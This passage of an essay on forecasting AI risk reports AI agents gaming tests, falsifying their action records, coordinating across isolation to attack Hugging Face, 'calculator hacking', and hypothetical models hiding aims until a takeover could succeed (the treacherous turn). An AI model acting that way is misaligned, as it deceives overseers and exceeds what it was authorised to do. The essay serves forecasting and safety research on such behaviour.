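so a higher score means a more dangerous request. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst request among n, they set S to 1/n, which gives

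ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

If pₙ is the chance that the worst request in n produces the behaviour, then in practice −ln pₙ shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n. The worst request in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer would have good reason to expect the behaviour even though no test request had produced it.

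Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the worst request in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each request's risk more efficiently and applies extreme-value theory to the results.

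The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. It also forecasts only how the same model will behave when it is used more. A developer can apply it to a new model before release, but has to measure that model's scores again, because the old model's values of a and b may no longer hold.

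### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to test a new model on requests that real users have already made. Researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model answer instead. An AI grader counts the misbehaviour in these answers to forecast its rate after release, and the same grader later checks the forecast against real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

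Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact. In 13 cases, the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 and replaying could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replaying predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did in 7.

But for GPT-5.4, the replay method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Nine of the rates had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so the old rate was a good forecast for them. The method was more accurate for 8 of the 11 that changed more, but a forecaster wouldn't know beforehand which those were. In practice, the method is useful for warning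 of large changes.

Williams and colleagues made their worst error in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the software had replicated the product perfectly.

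Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's release period than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may have caused some of that variation. The largest changes, however, came between models. A forecaster who starts from the previous model's rate should therefore use the rate from that model's most recent weeks.

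Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so there was no earlier rate to carry over. When the researchers later used GPT-5.1 to replay old conversations, their automated audit found the behaviour, which suggests that OpenAI could have found it this way before release. But a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Replaying also can't reveal a failure that occurs only in circumstances missing from the old conversations.

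### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications.

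Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that six months earlier, a typical publicly known reward hack involved a single agent altering a test or reading an answer file. Cotra had expected a few separate escapes, and was surprised by the number of agents, their cooperation and their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* takes nearly the opposite view of how predictable the attack was. It argues that the attack was in some sense a natural result, because AI models had cheated on benchmarks for years and had recently become excellent hackers. I think both views are right, but about different forecasts. Someone who used all benchmark cheating as the reference class could have confidently predicted that agents facing impossible tasks would try to cheat. But they couldn't have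 estimated from those cases how often hundreds of agents would jointly attack another company, and a forecast of "more cheating" would have badly underestimated the harm.

More tests of single agents wouldn't have helped. If a failure requires many agents that can reach one another, 10,000 such tests contain no relevant trials, and the rule of three doesn't apply. The incident doesn't provide a good rate for the future either. Dividing 1,200 by the number of agents launched would give a few per cent, but with a misleadingly small margin of error, because the agents weren't independent. Many joined after finding messages that others had left, so for forecasting a similar attack, the incident is closer to one event than to 1,200.

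OpenAI reports that agents had used the same internal software to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and that agents had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. These two incidents were reasons to expect something worse, but we can't calculate a base rate from them without a count of comparable test runs.

OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task attacks more than it is authorised to. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. The next model can be compared with these figures, though the same doubts apply about evaluation awareness and about tests built from an older model's failures. Training records could provide a longer history. METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and count how often they occurred,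 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

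## Could a break come that earlier models give no sign of?

The Hugging Face attack followed years of milder cheating, but misbehaviour would be harder to forecast if models avoided it until they were strong enough to succeed. Weaker models would then behave well whether or not stronger ones were dangerous, so their good record would be almost no evidence that stronger models were safe.

### Waiting until it would work

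In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher imagines how a good safety record could mislead careful people. In his scenario, driverless vehicles crash less often as their software gets smarter, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world, and it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. They release it, and it turns against them. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

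The argument has four steps:

1. A model may have an aim that its developers would not accept.
2. It acts on that aim only when it expects to succeed, because developers would retrain or shut down a model they caught.
3. Weaker models could not succeed.
4. Weaker models therefore behave well whether or not they have such an aim.

Suppose a model would gain G if an attempt succeeded and lose L if it failed. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above L/(G + L), which is 50% if G and L are equal. If five successive models faced that 50% threshold with chances of 1%, 5%, 15%, 35% and 60%, the first four would behave perfectly and the fifth would make the attempt. Behaviour would change suddenly at the fifth model even though ability had risen steadily.

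A forecaster can express the problem as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. Suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model is safe, a 10% chance that it misbehaves in 1% of tasks whatever its chances of success, and a 10% chance that it is waiting. The model then passes 1,000 tests in a row. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would pass them all only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the forecaster can practically rule it out. But a waiting model would pass as reliably as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The chance that the model is safe rises from 80% to 89%, and the chance that it is waiting rises from 10% to 11%. Passing another million tests of the same kind would not change either figure.

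Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that researchers can test only setups that don't put everyone's life at stake, and that the case that matters will differ somewhat from those tests. Yudkowsky's earlier list of reasons for pessimism, *AGI Ruin*, describes failure on the first really dangerous attempt as fatal, so nobody would be left to correct the forecast.

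A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the starting probability unchanged, so good behaviour isn't evidence of danger either. The 10% in the example was an assumption, and a case for a higher figure would need other evidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely. The fact that test results are weak evidence couldn't justify such a high figure by itself.

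### Good habits that don't carry over

A model could also turn dangerous without having hidden anything. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Once it is intelligent enough, it realizes that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Its goal stays the same throughout, but until then it has not thought of the harmful method.

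In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects something similar, which he calls the sharp left turn. In his example, a fictional developer trains an AI to follow instructions in games, to let certain characters switch it off and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, but the AI then becomes able to master subjects far from its training, such as bioengineering. It applies its skills in these new situations without the restraints it showed before.

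Soares's reason is that many different tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, so training keeps pushing a model towards them, but nothing pushes its goals towards the developers' goals as strongly. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these desires and invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

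If Soares is right, even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong with the weaker models. But evolution is a single case, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers it a weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape training. He prefers to compare training with animal breeding. He argues that if people had carefully bred humans for friendliness, they would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human abilities, though the method might fail far beyond it. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review, also presents the opposite claim, that good values carry over further than abilities do. It traces part of the disagreement to whether people imagine an AI learning by itself or under close supervision.

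Critics also object that no result could count against such arguments. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces one such critique of the 2025 book. Soares had already answered a version of this objection by naming in advance some results that he wouldn't find reassuring, such as models learning to answer moral questions as well as other questions. He admitted that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, which he called inconvenient. He said a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could models passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify those levels beforehand. His answer is therefore a reasonable defence of the mechanism but a poor basis for a confident forecast, because nobody can tell which good results would count against it.

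### More is different

In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expects larger AI systems to differ from smaller ones in kind, but doesn't assume that the differences will be disastrous. The idea comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour.

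Steinhardt lists four such changes in AI. Around 1995, cheap storage made it practical for machines to learn from large datasets, and around 2015, cheap computing made deep neural networks practical. In 2020, researchers found that large language models could learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. In 2021, researchers described "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it seems to have finished learning. After 1,000 training steps on some small mathematical datasets, networks solved every training problem but almost no new ones. Their scores on new problems rose sharply only after about 100,000 steps.

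Steinhardt argues from these dates that breaks are becoming more common, so extrapolating that trend is itself a reason to distrust extrapolation. Four hand-picked examples are weak evidence of a trend, and he acknowledges that his list probably favours recent events. The examples are much better evidence that breaks happen at all.

In the series *More Is Different for AI*, he advises combining experiments with philosophical reasoning. In a discussion of the first post, he guessed that most machine-learning researchers would rely 95% on experiments and 5% on philosophy to make predictions. He recommended a split closer to 50–50 and put himself at 70–30. A companion post, *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, adds thought experiments to two other guides, current AI systems and humans. Bostrom's story is useful in this way even to someone who doubts its ending, because it suggests testing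 whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it could succeed.

### Attempts that fail

Even if weaker models had a dangerous aim and were waiting for a chance to succeed, some might misjudge their chances and try too early. If such a model wrongly expected to succeed at one opportunity in every 10,000, on average, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt in 1,000 opportunities. In 100,000 opportunities, an attempt would be almost certain, so seeing none would be strong evidence of safety.

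An opportunity here means a situation in which the model could plausibly think it would get away with something. Millions of requests to tidy a spreadsheet may include no opportunities. Copies of one model are also likely to judge the same situation in the same way, so 100,000 copies in similar situations might amount to only a few independent trials. The reply is weakest if models learn to judge their chances accurately before they can succeed.

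Recent models have misbehaved in ways that people could detect, as in the sabotage scenario and the Hugging Face attack. These cases count against the claim that every model with an unwanted aim will wait until it is sure to succeed. They are weaker evidence about attempts to take control, a much larger aim than cheating on a test.

Developers also train new models to avoid the failures seen in earlier ones, which makes later good behaviour harder to interpret. For example, GPT-6 Astra's clean record on OpenAI's test for unauthorised attacks could mean that it lost its predecessor's tendency to make such attacks, or that it became better at recognising when it would be caught.

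Bostrom suggests that an AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers drew the wrong lesson and trusted their next system, which would have similar goals. If so, both good and bad behaviour would be uninformative. But the AI would have to predict how engineers would investigate it and what they would build afterwards. For a weak model, this is much less plausible than behaving well to avoid retraining.

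### Giving a model a false opportunity

Researchers can try to observe the dangerous aim early by making a weaker model believe it could succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this possibility, including training the model not to take the opportunity. Such an experiment challenges the claim that weaker models will behave well whether or not they have the aim, because a model's decision depends on what it believes about its chances.

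Suppose a waiting model would act in 30% of these staged opportunities. The chance that it would act in none of 20 is less than 1 in 1,000, so 20 clean runs would be strong evidence against waiting. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a waiting model would recognise all of them as staged, and so not act. The likelihood ratio then can't fall below about 0.1, however many clean runs the researchers collect. In the earlier example, a ratio of 0.1 would still reduce the probability of a waiting model from 11% to just over 1%.

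The 10% would be very hard to estimate, and it would probably rise as models got better at recognising tests. A bad result is easier to interpret because it shows that the model will act on an unwanted aim in at least some circumstances, though not how often those circumstances arise in real use.

Another approach is to train a hidden aim into a model on purpose and check whether tests can find it. This measures how good the tests are, but it can't show whether ordinary training produces such aims. Neither approach helps much with the sharp left turn, because a harmful plan can't be detected before the model has formed it.

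### What continuous progress would change

Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he thinks they can learn from failures before it. He argues that developers constantly train models to do impressive things, so training would select against a model that hid its abilities. He expects people to see slightly less impressive achievements before a model can develop a technology powerful enough to overwhelm humanity. He also sees no reason to expect one huge leap from weak models to strong ones, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases.

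This is a good reply to Soares's example, in which the AI moves far beyond its training in one go, but a weaker reply to the treacherous turn. Christiano accepts that, above some level of ability, models with many different motives would all behave well in training because doing so protects their influence. He also thinks an AI takeover could look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist.

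A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that even if progress is continuous, people must still generalise from cases where they can learn from failure to cases where failure kills them. The threshold example supports this. If each new model's chance of success rose by one percentage point, every model up to 50% would behave well and the one at 51% would not.

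Continuity still helps, because it makes the chance of success easier to track. Developers may not know a model's goals, but if abilities rise gradually and models can't hide them, developers can estimate what a model could do if it tried. That would give them some warning before good behaviour became poor evidence.

How much warning people get of a break depends on what they measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a debate in which Yudkowsky argues that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know which measure to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. Christiano, who considered a gradual takeoff more likely, still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast one, in which AI becomes enormously more powerful in a very short time.

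### Jumps in the history of technology

One way to check how often progress jumps is to look at past technologies. The research group AI Impacts did this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, begun in 2015 and last substantially revised in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and was growing by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention took it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

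| At least one jump of this kind | Trends, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 20 (53%) |
| 100 years or more | 15 (39%) |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 12 (32%) |

AI Impacts found 39 large jumps, 14 of them robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen about fourfold in roughly a thousand years before the first nuclear weapons raised it more than two-thousandfold.

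Some of the jumps came from steady progress that didn't show up in the record. For decades, ships set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Planes were getting faster, but they couldn't fly far enough to compete. In 1919, a plane crossed without stopping for the first time, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted it. This supports Christiano's view that there may be warning signs, though only a forecaster watching the right measure would see them.

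The 32% is not a usable base rate for AI, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes collecting about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly through social media, a bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts describes its result as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Some of the jumps also depend on the curve chosen for the old trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been hyperbolic.

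Converting the results into a yearly probability adds more uncertainty. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 0.1% chance each year. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. With six new frontier models a year, the second figure would give about an 8% chance each year, 80 times the first estimate.

The definition also suits slow trends better than fast ones. The ECI rises 14 points a year, so even a moderate jump would have to be about 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. AI Impacts would not have counted GPT-5, which was only about a year and a half ahead of the pre-2024 trend, or Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. It found no jump worth ten years or more of progress in the two AI trends it studied, chess and image recognition, but much smaller breaks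 can make a forecast for the next model badly wrong.

Grace found that the growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that forecasters should be more willing to expect faster growth after a jump.

The larger difficulty in applying these trends to the treacherous turn is that they measure things like speed, size and output, not whether a technology behaved well until it was strong enough to do otherwise. The history shows that large jumps in capability can follow long periods of steady progress, but it provides no estimate of how often good behaviour suddenly ends.

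## How should a forecast allow for a break?

The history of technology doesn't reliably show how often trends break, but a forecaster still has to predict the next model's score. If the trend seems to have changed recently, the forecaster must decide how much of the older data to keep. The scores since the change follow the current trend, but an estimate based on so few of them is noisy. Adding older scores reduces the noise but pulls the estimate towards a growth rate that may no longer hold.

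### How much old data to keep

Economists often have to forecast after a break, and many use only the data since then. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that this is often a mistake, even when the forecaster knows exactly when the break happened. Data from before the break are most useful when the break was small, when there are few observations since, and when the data became noisier at the break.

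Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give a simple formula for the trade-off. Suppose each new model improves on the last by an average gain plus independent noise, and the average gain changed once. The forecaster predicts the next gain by averaging the latest n gains, v of which date from before the break. The expected squared error is

σ²(1 + λ²(v/n)² + 1/n)

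where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and λ is the change in the average gain divided by σ. The 1 is the next model's own noise, which no method can remove. The middle term is the squared bias from the old data, and 1/n is the noise in the average. Each extra old gain increases the bias and reduces the noise.

A forecaster can average the forecasts from many windows instead of choosing one. With three gains since the break and 12 before it, the forecaster would make one forecast from the latest three gains, another from the latest four, and so on up to all 15, then average the 13 results. The newest gains count most because they are in every window.

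Another method, discounting, gives each gain less weight the older it is. The forecast is

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T) × (y_T + γ·y_(T−1) + γ²·y_(T−2) + … + γ^(T−1)·y_1)

where y_T is the newest of T gains, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose γ is 0.8, the 12 old gains were all 3 points and the three new ones were all 5. Before rescaling, the new gains have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which add up to 2.44, and all 15 weights add up to 4.82. The new gains therefore have 51% of the weight, and the forecast is 0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 3, or about 4.0 points. A plain average of all 15 gains would give 3.4.

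The table compares these methods on the same 15 gains, now with noise of 2 points. It shows the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points, in the estimated average gain for different true values of the new average.

| Method | Still 3 | Now 4 | Now 5 | Now 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest three gains only | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| All 15 gains | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.68 | 3.24 |
| Average over 13 windows | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.32 | 2.41 |
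| Discounting, γ = 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 2.09 |

Window averaging and discounting do best after a small break and reasonably well if there was no break. After a large break, dropping the old data works much better.

The best γ depends on the size and date of the break, which the forecaster usually doesn't know. In Pesaran and Pick's calculations for series of 100 observations, discounting with γ = 0.95 did better than window averaging after large breaks and worse after small ones, while γ = 0.99 gave the opposite result. In their tests on weekly returns from 20 stock-index futures, window averaging produced errors about 3% smaller than those from using only data since the last detected break, and the improvement was statistically significant for eight or nine of the series.

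In simulations, Pesaran and Timmermann found that estimating the date of a large break and using only later data worked well. After a small break, averaging forecasts from different data windows, without trying to date the break, worked better. Calculating the ideal amount of pre-break data to keep usually did slightly worse than dropping all of it, because the calculation relied on poor estimates of the break's size and date. Even with 100 observations and a fairly large break after the 75th, the dating procedure put the break at the 62nd on average. A series of a dozen AI models would give worse estimates, which favours averaging unless the break is obvious.

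For failure rates, Bayesian statisticians have a similar tool called a power prior. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1, so each old trial counts as a fraction *a* of a new one. Suppose an old model failed 20 of 1,000 tests and its successor has failed 5 of its first 100. With *a* = 1, the most likely rate for the new model is 25 in 1,100, or 2.3%. With *a* = 0, it is 5%. With *a* = 0.05, the old results count as one failure in 50 tests, and the estimate is 6 in 150, or 4%.

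Setting *a* as low as 0.05 is reasonable if rates typically differ between models by a factor of two, as in the earlier example of misbehaviour rates. In that case, 1,000 tests of one old model provide about as much information about the next model's rate as a single failure by the next model would. Nobody can estimate *a* from only two models, so the forecaster should show how the result changes with *a*.

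### A break that has not happened yet

All these methods assume that no further break happens before the outcome is known. Pesaran and Timmermann note that if another break might happen, the forecaster also has to consider what the growth rate could be afterwards. The simplest way to do this is to make a separate forecast for each possibility and weight it by how likely that possibility is.

Suppose a quantity such as the time horizon doubles every four months. In a year it will double three times, growing 8-fold. If the doubling time fell to two months today, the quantity would double six times and grow 64-fold. With a 20% chance of that switch, the median forecast is still 8-fold growth, because the old trend has an 80% chance. But the mean is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 64, or 19.2-fold, and two-thirds of it comes from the less likely outcome. Growth in this example is either 8-fold or 64-fold, so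 a 19-fold increase is not a likely result.

If there is also a 10% chance of a slowdown that lengthens the doubling time to eight months, the mean falls only to 18.7-fold.

The timing of a break matters much more. If the 20% chance of a break is spread evenly over the year, a break comes halfway through on average, and mean growth falls to 11.8-fold. The median is still 8-fold, and there is a 5% chance of growth above about 38-fold.

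Safety decisions often depend on that upper tail. Suppose a developer's monitoring will remain adequate as long as the time horizon grows less than 30-fold. The median of 8 and the mean of 19.2 are both below that limit, yet with a 20% chance of an immediate switch, there is a 20% chance that the monitoring will be inadequate. If being unprepared would cost ten times as much as upgrading the monitoring now, the developer should upgrade whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%. With the break spread over the year, the chance is only about 7%, so the developer could wait. A forecast that gave only the median couldn't distinguish these cases.

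The 20% is hard to justify precisely. METR's time-horizon series covers about seven years and contains one well-supported acceleration, in 2024, which suggests roughly a 13% chance of another each year. Counting Anthropic's recent acceleration as a second raises this to 25%. With so few breaks, a forecaster should try several probabilities and check whether the decision changes.

### Causes as early evidence

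A break in the scores can take months to detect, but its cause may be visible sooner. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of the switch to two-month doubling at 10%, then learns that a developer has adopted a new training method. If such news is three times as likely before a break as at other times, the probability rises to 25%. The median forecast is still an 8-fold increase, but the mean rises from 13.6-fold to 22-fold.

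How the forecast should change depends on what caused the break. In April 2026, Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A larger model brings some future progress forward, which justifies raising the forecast's level but not its growth rate. If AI is doing more of the research, the growth rate could rise too. Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely, and said that the next few months' scores would help show which explanation was right. Anthropic's later scores also pointed to faster growth.

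Some forecasters now extrapolate the cause directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to base its forecasts of automated programming on METR's time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The method subtracts 1 from the speed-up and estimates how quickly the remainder doubles. If programmers are now 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and after two doublings they would be three times as fast. This avoids having to decide what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, but it depends on measuring the speed-up accurately, which is difficult.

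METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, then led to a large revision. In August, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that AI researchers would surpass the best human ones before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the contributors forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. METR's estimate of AI's contribution is relevant evidence, but it isn't independent of the scores, because it starts from their acceleration. Treating the two as separate confirmations would count some of the evidence twice.

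Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people revised their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but later thought that extra computing power for experiments was a likely driver of the acceleration. If so, the pace depends on how long developers can keep adding it. Tadepalli also points out that faster automation of AI research doesn't show that the resulting systems will surpass experts in every other field, where data may be harder to collect.

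A plausible cause can also have a smaller effect than expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonably compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs could bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. Developers scaled up both, but GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress was faster than before, but without a very large jump. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically.

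Developers announce new methods with almost every model, so it is easy to find one that could explain a surprising score. Suppose a forecaster gives accurate 90% ranges for six new models a year. Even without a break, there is a 47% chance that at least one score that year will fall outside its range. Someone who treats each surprise as a break will keep discarding useful data. In the earlier table, when nothing had changed, using only the newest three gains more than doubled the error.

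Forecasters can write down the effect they expect a cause to have before the scores arrive. If they expect a new training method to raise growth by half, for example, they can say which scores would count against that, and by when.

### A median revised within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The longest horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised the median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Continuing the four-month doubling time would have given about 39 hours.

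Seven weeks later, on 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. METR had by then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the estimate literally because the interval was so wide, but pointed out that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. AI agents had completed some well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

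The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence for choosing between the two trends. Starting from Opus 4.5, the slow trend predicted about 6 hours and the fast trend about 7, so the estimate was higher than both predictions. Its interval was so wide that the result was only about 1.2 times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one. Someone who had thought the two trends equally likely should have raised their probability for the fast trend from 50% to about 55% on that estimate alone.

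METR's November results put recent models at roughly 40 hours. The January forecast's median looks too low, while its 80th percentile was about right. The March guess of more than 100 hours looks too high, although METR has changed its tasks and the year isn't over.

Cotra didn't raise every forecast. Her January post gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. In March, she kept that forecast at about 10% in Planned Obsolescence, because research also needs judgement and creativity, which AI systems still seemed to lack.

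### Missed breaks or too much caution?

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts on 24 October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

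Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but growth stayed on the faster trend. The AI Futures Project similarly assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, the midpoint between 4 and 7, until *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered it to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. One reason for the change was that growth looks faster on METR's new task suite, even for the same models.

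The forecasts below show how much of the error came from not extending the recent trend.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast | Recent trend extended | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, time horizon (January 2026) | 24 hours | About 39 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| Cotra, ECI (January 2026) | 169 | 169 | 162.5 by June |
| Todd, FrontierMath (August 2025) | 32% | About 85%, as of January 2026 | 94% by September |

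Cotra's ECI forecast added one year's growth of 15.5 points to the record of 154, and by June the record was about two points ahead of that line. Where Cotra hedged between two trends, the forecast was too low. Todd admits to another mistake, extrapolating percentages as if equal gains were equally hard, when scores on an S-shaped curve rise fastest in the middle. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 40% at the end of 2025, and Planned Obsolescence calculated in January that an ECI of 169 would correspond to about 85%. Most of the rise can therefore be explained without a further break.

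A survey of 421 forecasters suggests that people can predict benchmarks well when they follow the trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, they expected a score of 1.1 and models reached 1.13. They did worst on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Judging by the few dozen who explained their answers, one reason was that people hadn't extrapolated the existing scores. Most of the 421 already expected rapid progress, so the public would probably have done worse.

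Revenue is a better example of a missed acceleration. The same forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, whereas it grew about 4.8-fold. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the difference.

Some of the errors in mathematics differed from these because forecasters had no series of scores to extrapolate. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, partly because finding new ideas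 might have proved much harder than solving problems with known answers.

Cotra's other forecasts also show uneven progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten tasks in August and estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than Cotra had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, while video and practical logistics were roughly on track. No AI had organised a 100-guest wedding by itself.

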